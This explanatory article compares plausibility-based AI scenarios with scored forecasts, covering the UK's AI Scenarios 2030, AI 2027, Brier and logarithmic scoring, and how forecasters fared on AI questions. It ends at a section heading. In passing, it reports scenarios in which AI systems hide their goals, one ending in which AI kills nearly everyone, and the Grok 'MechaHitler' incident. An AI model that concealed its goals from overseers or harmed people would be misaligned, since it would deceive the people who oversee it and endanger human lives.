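# Judging plausibility-based scenarios of transformative AI: impact criteria and forecast accuracy

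## What is a plausibility-based scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

In scenario planning, a group prepares for an uncertain future by writing several different accounts of how it could unfold and working out what it would do in each. Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, started the practice in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in business in the 1970s. Forecasting, the more familiar method, means stating what will happen, or how likely it is, so that other people can check the statement afterwards. Governments and research groups now use both methods to think about artificial intelligence. Forecasters judge a statement by whether it came true, while scenario planners, who don't claim that any of their scenarios will come true, usually judge them by whether they changed what people thought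 and did.

### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Karnofsky (2016) defined it this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Readers kept taking this to mean something smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The definition depends on AI's effect on the world rather than the kind of machine, so two people can agree about what an AI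 system can do and still disagree about whether it is transformative.

A *forecast* is a statement about a defined future event or quantity that someone can later check, and it usually includes a probability. For example, Muehlhauser repeats Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036.

A *scenario* is a connected account of how the future could unfold, written for use in thinking and planning. Scholars have complained for decades that nobody agrees on the word, but when Spaniol and Rowland (2018) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions in *Defining scenario*, they found more agreement than the complaints suggest. A scenario concerns the future and the external forces that shape it, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another.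 A *scenario set* is two or more contrasting scenarios meant for use together. A *scenario exercise* is an event in which people build, read or play through scenarios and discuss what follows for their decisions.

### Three schools of scenario work

Practitioners disagree about what a scenario should show. In *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, Crawford follows earlier reviews in naming three main approaches.

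Scenario planners in the plausibility-based school, also known as intuitive logics, describe what could happen without attaching a probability to any scenario. Pierre Wack's team at Shell made the approach famous, and *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the standard method.

The preference-based school, which the French philosopher Gaston Berger founded under the name *La Prospective*, studies what people want to happen and how they might get there. A recent AI example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long story in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence by ten years. *AI 2040* explicitly describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction.

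The probability-based school tries to identify which futures are likely. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes the version Millett worked with at the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation. Experts chose up to 24 factors, gave each factor two to four possible outcomes by a target year, and assigned every outcome a starting probability. They then estimated in a matrix how much each outcome would raise or lower the probability of every other. A program used those values to move each probability up to one or down to zero, which produced consistent sets of outcomes. It ranked the sets by how often they occurred, and each set was a scenario with a likelihood attached.

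### How planners build a plausibility-based set

Plausibility-based scenario work begins with a user and a decision. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) advise organisations to spend twice as much time deciding what the scenarios are for as producing them. They also distinguish an organisation's immediate surroundings (customers, suppliers, competitors) from the wider conditions it cannot influence. The scenarios describe how the wider conditions might change and how that would affect the immediate surroundings. They leave out the user's own decisions because the scenarios are meant to test those decisions.

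Next the group lists driving forces, meaning anything that could make a difference to the question. In *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde use the invented example of a mining company that sells rare-earth metals to makers of electric-car batteries and wants to think about its valuation five years ahead. The group's list includes future electricity prices, the spread of charging stations and rival forms of transport. The group then draws arrows between forces that affect one another, until each cluster of forces leads to a single outcome, such as the number of electric cars sold.

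The third step is to select uncertainties. For each of the most important clusters, the group names two extreme but plausible outcomes, such as 20 million and 100 million for car sales. It then ranks the clusters by how unsure it is which extreme the outcome will be closer to, and keeps the top two. If these are car sales and the central bank's interest rate, with extremes of −2% and 15% for the rate, crossing them gives a grid of four combinations. The group writes a story for each combination, with a chronology and an account of who does what and why.

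Scenario planners conventionally use two uncertainties, but some who work on AI use more. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, uses two: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, uses six. The office wanted scenarios that any department could use to test policy, and it built its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. That set had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the inconsistent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

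For the 2026 update, the officials kept the method and rewrote the scenarios. The six uncertainties are now the capability of AI, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The five scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. None includes a policy response by the British government, for the same reason that the mining company leaves its own strategy out of its grid.

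The last step is to test strategies against each scenario. Ramírez and colleagues describe a three-day workshop in 2016 where about 25 managers selected by the engine maker Rolls-Royce developed three scenarios for 2040. Afterwards, anyone who proposed an investment had to show how it would fare in all three scenarios and what the company should do about it. Management rejected proposals that didn't. Planners insist on contrasting scenarios because testing a plan against three similar ones reveals little more than testing it against one.

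### The dispute over probabilities

The British officials excluded estimates of likelihood from the scope of their work. A newcomer may find this evasive, because a minister with limited money would surely like to know whether the Take-Off scenario has a 2% or a 40% chance of happening. Proponents of plausibility-based scenarios have reasons for refusing to give such estimates, some stronger than others.

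The main objection to assigning probabilities to scenarios is that probabilities over a set of outcomes must add up to one, which requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. Nobody can make that list over a long horizon, because the future holds possibilities that nobody has imagined. Derbyshire and colleagues report that Shell's planners rejected probabilities for this reason.

Derbyshire (2016), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds the fullest version of the argument in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Suppose a planner gives three outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then thinks of a fourth and gives it 20%. The first three must now total 80% (40%, 24% and 16%, if reduced in proportion), although the planner has learned nothing new about any of them. Shackle objected to this and proposed that people instead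 rate how surprised they would be by each outcome, from not at all surprised to astonished. Any number of outcomes can have a surprise score of zero at once, and adding a new outcome doesn't change the existing scores.

The obvious reply is to reserve some probability for "something else". Shackle answered that in doing so the planner only concedes that the list is incomplete, and must still redo the sums whenever a new possibility emerges from the remainder. He was right that the size of the reserve is a guess, and his argument does count against dividing probability among a handful of whole stories. The officials behind the British set, for example, say that their five scenarios are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and that the real future will mix elements of several, so giving them percentages that add up to 100 would be meaningless. But people who use Shackle's argument tend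 to overstate it, because it doesn't show that nobody can put a probability on a well-defined event. The question of whether transformative AI will arrive by 2036 has two answers, yes and no, which exclude each other and cover every possibility, however strange the route.

Shackle also objected that frequencies come from repeated trials, while some decisions destroy the conditions in which people made them. Shell could not cut its refining capacity many times over and count the results. Defenders of subjective probability, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, reply that they need no trials. Derbyshire and colleagues raise a different objection. Suppose a woman knows everything about the two players in one tennis match and judges them evenly matched, but knows nothing about the players in a second match. She may say 50% both times, yet she might bet only on the first match, because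 50% doesn't show how much evidence supports it. This seems the better objection for AI, where evidence about the 2030s is thin, though it is a reason to report something alongside the probability and not obviously a reason to withhold it.

Shell also had a practical motive. Its former chief economist, Michael Jefferson, recalled that participants focused on the numbers and then lost interest in futures that looked unlikely but could do great damage.

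Millett also argues from psychology, but in favour of assigning probabilities. In his experience, teams told to treat all scenarios equally drift towards the ones they find interesting, which tend to be those that suit the company's habits and hopes. He argues that assigning probabilities makes them consider likely futures they dislike. It also makes people explain their reasoning, which exposes hidden assumptions to criticism from colleagues, and planners can revise the probabilities as news arrives. He recommends the practice when the organisation has the time and money, the team is comfortable treating probabilities as revisable judgements, and the managers respect quantitative work. He drew on more than 100 projects, most of them using the probability-based method he had helped to develop, and he offers no comparison with teams that didn't use probabilities. Jefferson's recollection is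 the same sort of evidence for the opposing view.

Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin tried to get past the stand-off in 2014. Derbyshire summarises the two camps as divided along three older lines: qualitative versus quantitative work, hoping to approximate prediction versus thinking it impossible, and scenario planning as an art versus a science. Ramírez and Selin argued that planners had wrongly treated plausibility and probability as an either/or choice, when they could combine the two in a wider range of ways. The camps remain divided, however. In an article three years later, Ramírez and his colleagues still assigned no probabilities and dismissed "best case" and "worst case" scenarios as disguised forecasts. Yet the same article defines "plausible" as neither too improbable nor too familiar, which evidently involves some judgement of likelihood, even without a number. Derbyshire, Önkal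 and Aven (2025) warn in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that if ordinary participants do not keep plausibility and probability apart, asking them for plausibility will not stretch their thinking.

### A scenario that is also a forecast

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario of recent years, belongs to none of the three schools. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which an American company automates its own research and reaches superhuman AI within about two years. They called it their best guess, aimed for predictive accuracy, and made the predictions concrete so that people could look back years later and see who had been right. *AI 2027* is a *scenario forecast*, meaning a single detailed story that its authors offer as their best guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used the term on Lawfare's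 podcast.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more useful to argue with, but also less likely to come true. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland said that the main points of the scenario he co-wrote, such as the rough timing, the misalignment of the AI systems and the involvement of government, were what he and his co-authors thought most likely. They knew that many of the details were improbable. For instance, they had to give the AI systems some particular goals, and Lifland recalled putting the chance of the ones they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%.

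They also could not simply write down the most likely event at each point, because the resulting story would be less eventful than the whole period is likely to be. Lifland imagined an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, but if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

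*AI 2027* is only a little like a scenario set, because its two endings branch from one shared story and superhuman AI is close in both. In one ending, the company races ahead and AI kills nearly everyone; in the other, it slows down and humanity survives. Lifland said the authors wanted to show what success might look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. A government that wanted to know how its policy would fare if progress stalled would learn nothing from either ending, but could use Slow Burn instead.

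A plausibility-based scenario and a forecast can describe similar events, but their writers make different claims about them. Take-Off, the fifth British scenario, and *AI 2027* both include an arms race between the United States and China, neglected safety work and AI systems with concealed goals. The British officials ask readers to suppose that this happens and to consider what they would do, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, say they expect something like it.

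### What to judge a scenario by

People can judge a scenario in three ways. They can compare it with what happens, as they would a forecast. They can apply *quality criteria* to the text, asking whether the story is plausible, consistent, relevant to its users, challenging, and different enough from the others in its set. Chermack and colleagues concede that the field has no standard objective version of these criteria. Finally, people can apply *impact criteria*, asking whether the scenarios changed how users understood their situation, gave them better options, and led them to act. The plausibility-based school bases most of its case on these impact criteria.

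Plausibility-based scenarios and forecasts cannot always be judged by a single standard each. The British officials say they are not making predictions, but one of their key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI should remain highly concentrated towards 2030, which anyone will be able to check. *AI 2027* aims to be accurate, but it is also meant to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future.

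## How is forecast accuracy scored, and why do scenarios not fit the score?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would follow it, which made him wonder what "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected checkable economic and political forecasts from a wide range of experts and waited to see whether they came true. In a 2005 book he concluded that the experts were no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

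To compare forecasters like this, researchers need a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Brier wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that people had argued for more than half a century about how to verify weather forecasts, largely because they couldn't agree on a scale for how good a forecast was. The scale he proposed is still the most common one.

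### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score for that forecast is (*p* − *o*)². Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Researchers average the score over many questions, since one good score may be luck.

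The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The 70% forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most for confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of zero and it happens, the Brier score is 1 but the logarithmic score is infinite.

Both scores have a property that makes them useful for judging people: forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the true chance as they see it. Suppose the true chance is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*. With probability *q* the event happens and the score is (1 − *p*)². With probability 1 − *q* it doesn't, and the score is *p*². The expected score is therefore

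*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* = *q*. If the true chance is 0.6, a forecaster who reports 0.6 expects a score of 0.24. One who reports 0.8 to sound more decisive expects 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse.

Statisticians call such a score *proper*, and many reasonable-looking scores are not. If researchers used the unsquared distance between *p* and *o*, the honest forecast of 0.6 would have an expected score of 0.48, while a claim of complete certainty would have a better expected score of 0.40, so forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

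### Calibration and resolution

A Brier score combines two skills. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Resolution* is the ability to tell the occasions when something will happen from the occasions when it won't. (Confusingly, forecasters also say that a question has "resolved" when its answer is known.)

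Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Ben forecasts 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He forecasts 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, but his average Brier score is 0.15, which is better than Anna's 0.21. The difference of 0.06 is his resolution, the average squared distance between the frequency of rain in each of his groups and the overall 30%. In general, the average Brier score equals the miscalibration, minus the resolution, plus a term that depends only on how common the event is.

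Resolution falls as events get further away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead separated events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Questions about transformative AI often concern events ten or twenty years away.

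Calibration is easier to achieve when a crowd makes the forecasts. An October 2026 study covered about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, events happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found one such bias on Kalshi and Polymarket, two markets where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Prices on political events were too close to 50%. A crowd's calibration depends on the subject and on how far off the event is, so a good record on interest rates may not carry over to AI.

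### Why a scenario has no score

The scoring formulas need a probability, and a plausibility-based scenario doesn't include one. A scorer could supply one by treating a whole story as one event or by treating a scenario set as a list of possible outcomes, but neither method works well.

If a story has 20 independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Even an excellent forecaster, who gets nine details in ten right, would therefore rarely write a wholly correct story. The details of a real story aren't independent. If a company automates its own research, for example, faster progress and a worried government both become more likely. Such links raise the chance that the whole story is right, but never above the chance of its least likely detail. The whole of *AI 2027* therefore can't be more likely than the 10% or 20% Lifland gives for the AI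 systems' goals.

Scoring the whole story also produces perverse results. A forecaster who honestly gives the 20-detail story a 12% probability expects a Brier score of about 0.11. That looks very good, but it comes from saying that the story probably won't happen. A ridiculous story would earn an even better score, because anyone could safely give it a probability near zero.

Graders can instead split the story into separate claims and check each one. *AI 2027* has been graded this way by its own authors. The method is fair to a scenario forecast, which states what its authors expected. But a simple tally gives a correct revenue figure as much weight as a correct account of who ends up controlling the AI, and it leaves out whether the events connect as the story says.

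For a scenario set, the scorer can use the version of the Brier score that covers several outcomes, which adds up (*p* − *o*)² over all of them. Suppose a planner writes four scenarios and the scorer treats them as equally likely, at 25% each. Whichever one occurs, the score is

(0.25 − 1)² + 3 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75.

A set of four equally likely scenarios gets a Brier score of 0.75 if one of them comes true, whether experts spent a year developing the set or someone wrote it in a few minutes. The logarithmic score has the same defect, since it is always ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for such a set. With *n* equally likely scenarios the Brier score is 1 − 1/*n*, so two scenarios score 0.5 and five score 0.8. Lower scores are better, so a planner who cared about the score would write fewer scenarios, which works against the purpose of scenario planning.

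The score varies with the outcome only if someone assigns the scenarios unequal probabilities. With 70% on one scenario and 10% on each of the others, the score is 0.12 if the favourite occurs and 1.32 if another does. But it measures that person's forecast, and the scenarios could be well or badly made whatever the score.

This scoring assumes that exactly one of the scenarios happens. If none does, no outcome can be set to 1 and the forecast can't be scored. If a scorer enters four zeros anyway, the planner gets 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, which is better than the 0.75 they would get if one of the scenarios happened. Adding "none of these" as a fifth outcome fixes this, but the planner would again have to guess how much probability to reserve for "something else". Someone would also have to decide how to score a future that resembles half of one scenario and a third of another, which is the kind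 of future the British officials expect.

Forecasters have tried to solve this problem with a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock leads, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute gave panelists several scenarios of AI progress and asked them to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each one came closest to reality. One scenario will always be the closest, even if none matches reality exactly, so the predictions can be scored against the panel's vote.

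The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the "rapid" scenario. The institute's report at first presented this as a 23% probability, but changed the wording after a reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that nobody had asked for probabilities. An expert could expect a scenario to get 23% of the votes while thinking it has almost no chance of getting the most votes. These forecasts can be scored against the vote, but the experts are forecasting a panel's opinion.

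### No score yet for the main event

Forecasters do make well-defined, probabilistic forecasts about AI, and the scoring rules apply to those. The difficulty is that the events people care about most haven't happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They define *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The term describes what machines can do, not their effect on the world, but forecasters of AGI and of transformative AI face the same problem.

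The RAND researchers found no resolved forecasts of AGI, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Older predictions were mostly informal and vague, and in an earlier analysis of 95 of them, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. A good record on other questions isn't enough, because a person may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90% on some test by next year and badly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the subject, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

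Even the event being forecast is hard to define. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. A forecaster could look right or wrong depending on which of these a judge scored. LEAP uses a stricter definition, under which an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question is then settled by whether most panelists agree that such a system exists. Nobody can yet score the median expert's forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, an expected date of 2050.

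### What the resolved AI questions show

Forecasters can be scored on questions that resolve sooner, and several hundred people now have results. The longest-running test is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about risks to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the questions have resolved and that both groups underestimated AI.

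Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, while experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Brier scores for these two forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, which makes the groups look about equally wrong. Their logarithmic scores, 3.8 and 2.5, are further apart, so anyone who ranks forecasters on surprising AI events should say which scoring rule they used.

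Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. This partly reflects the choice of questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

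A more optimistic group forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the outcomes as follows.

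| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
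| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but much further off on revenue and public opinion, which are questions about AI's effect on the world and matter more for transformative AI. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

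Newer results from LEAP mostly show people underestimating AI progress. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the longest software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours the task would take a human expert. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the figure was 1.5 hours, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours.

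Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, scored his own and others' forecasts in October. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he recalls forecasting 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90bn of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100bn in July.

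Forecasts missed by the most in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, the most famous open problems in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave it a 5% chance for that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

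The same article, written after conversations with the institute's staff, calls AI a forecasting anomaly and reports two explanations. Some experts see no anomaly, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should still happen one time in twenty, and because progress on one AI question tends to come with progress on the others. If so, ten misses in the same direction are closer to one unlucky result than to ten independent ones. Others suspect that the usual method of good forecasters, which is to start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust a little, may fail in a field where people who reasoned from a big theory, such as the idea that larger models keep getting better, have done well.

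The first explanation is statistically correct, so a long list of AI questions is a much smaller test than it looks. It is less convincing as an excuse, because forecasters made the same mistake in 2022 and again in 2025 and 2026, after seeing plenty of evidence of fast progress.

Some of the apparent pessimism comes from scoring forecasts before their deadlines. A question such as "Will AI do this by 2030?" can resolve as yes on any day, but as no only at the deadline. Scoring such questions in 2026 therefore counts the early successes and leaves out whatever hasn't happened yet. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrated the effect with 435,259 forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 of the 2,018 events had deadlines still in the future, yet including them visibly changed the calibration curve. The bias affects verdicts on the Millennium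 Prize forecasts and on end-of-2026 targets that AI reached early. It doesn't affect the table above, where everyone waited until the end of 2025 to score the forecasts.

The outcomes used to score forecasts can also be unreliable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the records. New versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the old scale, testing procedures changed, and many of the repeated measurements came from a handful of sources. Sarma and colleagues add that developers sometimes train on material that overlaps with the test. A forecaster can therefore predict a score correctly and still learn little about what AI can do.

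The evidence so far suggests that even with perfect measurements, a good record on these questions would not tell us whom to trust about the 2030s and beyond. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

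Accuracy scoring works well where there are many questions and the answers arrive quickly. On ForecastBench, the institute's running test of forecasting skill, superforecasters score 68.9 points and the best specialised AI system scores 68.8, Harford reports. Researchers can detect that near-tie because they have many short-range outcomes to compare. For forecasts over decades, Astral Codex Ten could point to only one encouraging study, which covered 25 years and tested only humans.

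### Using forecasts to build scenarios

Sarma and colleagues conclude that decision-makers should use forecasts to structure scenarios, not optimise around a single date. They compare AGI with a war over Taiwan. Defence planners prepare for such a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially ones that nobody has prepared for. On this view, a forecast of AGI by 2030 is useful even if the date turns out to be wrong, because it adds early arrival to the list of things to plan for.

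The RAND researchers do count forecasts as evidence. They rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific dates as weak ones. They also want plans to include triggers that would force officials to rethink, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. The comparison with Taiwan shows that a government can start planning without a probability, but not how it should divide its money among the plans.

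RAND also recommends conditional forecasts. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether a policy would change that chance, so forecasters should estimate it under each policy. This would bring forecasting closer to scenario planning, but it would also introduce one of the same scoring problems. If the government never adopts a policy, nobody can score the forecast that assumed it, and prediction markets have to refund the bets. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which they can't do with AI policy.

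Forecasters have good reason to insist on scoring, because experts and language models can produce a sensible-sounding justification for almost anything. Harford describes Tetlock's programme as an attempt to get past such talk and test for real skill, and Hindustan Times notes that numbers make it easier to "weed out the charlatans". If a planner says only that something could happen, no event will show that the planner was wrong. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) therefore say in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecast usually needs a target that people can evaluate without ambiguity. AI Futures Project seems to agree, since it registers numerical forecasts alongside stories such as *AI 2027*. It says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that comparing its 2025 forecasts with events was useful enough to repeat.

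The reply is strongest against the factual claims that planners make in passing and against their choice of scenarios. Someone at RAND or in a ministry has to decide which futures are plausible enough to prepare for, and faces no penalty for choosing badly. Triggers could help because forecasters can give each one a probability and a date, then later check how accurate they were.

But a scenario exercise is also supposed to benefit its participants, and no accuracy score measures that. Harford, who is sympathetic to scoring, thinks much of the value of scenario planning comes from getting experts and decision-makers to think about the unexpected together. Forecasting can affect its participants too. Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation.

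## What happened when AI scenarios were graded against events?

People have compared *AI 2027* with events more closely than any other AI scenario, and it was written to allow this comparison. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of models (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) to speed up its own research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a blogger who helped write the scenario, summarises the plot. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes the human level around the middle of the year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The American government turns the AI companies into something like defence contractors. China steals the weights of the leading model (the numbers that make up a trained model), and both countries cut corners on safety to win the race.

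Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, but his median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario appeared, and several co-authors expected it even later. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move faster. Kokotajlo and his co-authors should therefore have expected events to move more slowly than in the story, and a grade somewhat below 100% doesn't show that they were wrong.

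### The authors' own grades

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project), published in February 2026, contains the authors' first grades of their own scenario. It estimates how fast reality moved compared with the scenario for each of 15 quantitative predictions. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300bn when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Valuations in the scenario reached $500bn in June, and OpenAI's had reached that figure by October. The increase took about six months instead of the predicted two, so by a simple calculation reality moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

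The authors then averaged the results by category, which gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace depending on the method, or "roughly 65%" in their summary. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where progress mostly kept to the predicted pace. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have needed to average only about 53% to produce the overall mean of 75%. The authors chose the less flattering figure because they didn't think computing power deserved almost half the weight. Their argument is reasonable, since most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

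The choice affects the dates that readers take away. In the story, the advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and lasts all year. At 65% of the story's pace, it would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. At 84%, it would start in about May 2027.

| Item | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
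| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Valuation of $500bn | June 2025 | reached by October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors clearly overestimated progress on the coding benchmark. They expected the best score to rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose 2.5. Their revenue prediction was nearly right. They judged that the speed-up of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the start of the scenario.

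The forecast for METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete 80% of the time was accurate or too fast, depending on which version is graded. AI advanced at 1.04 times the pace implied by a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. Lifland apologised for the curve in a forum thread, *tdko's shortform*, and accepted that it was reasonable to judge the authors by it. That seems right, because it was the curve readers saw.

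The authors graded the rest of the story more loosely, writing a comment such as "seems correct" or "fairly accurate" under each passage for 2025. The story has companies advertising AI agents that order a burrito, and the authors accepted an OpenAI demonstration of an agent booking a trip as a match. The story also has no more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, later started calling itself MechaHitler, and the authors left open whether this counted, because users had partly provoked it. They admitted that a long passage on how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when published and was an easy prediction. One reader asked how they could grade the claim about the leading company's advantage without saying which company was in the lead.

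### A count of 53 predictions

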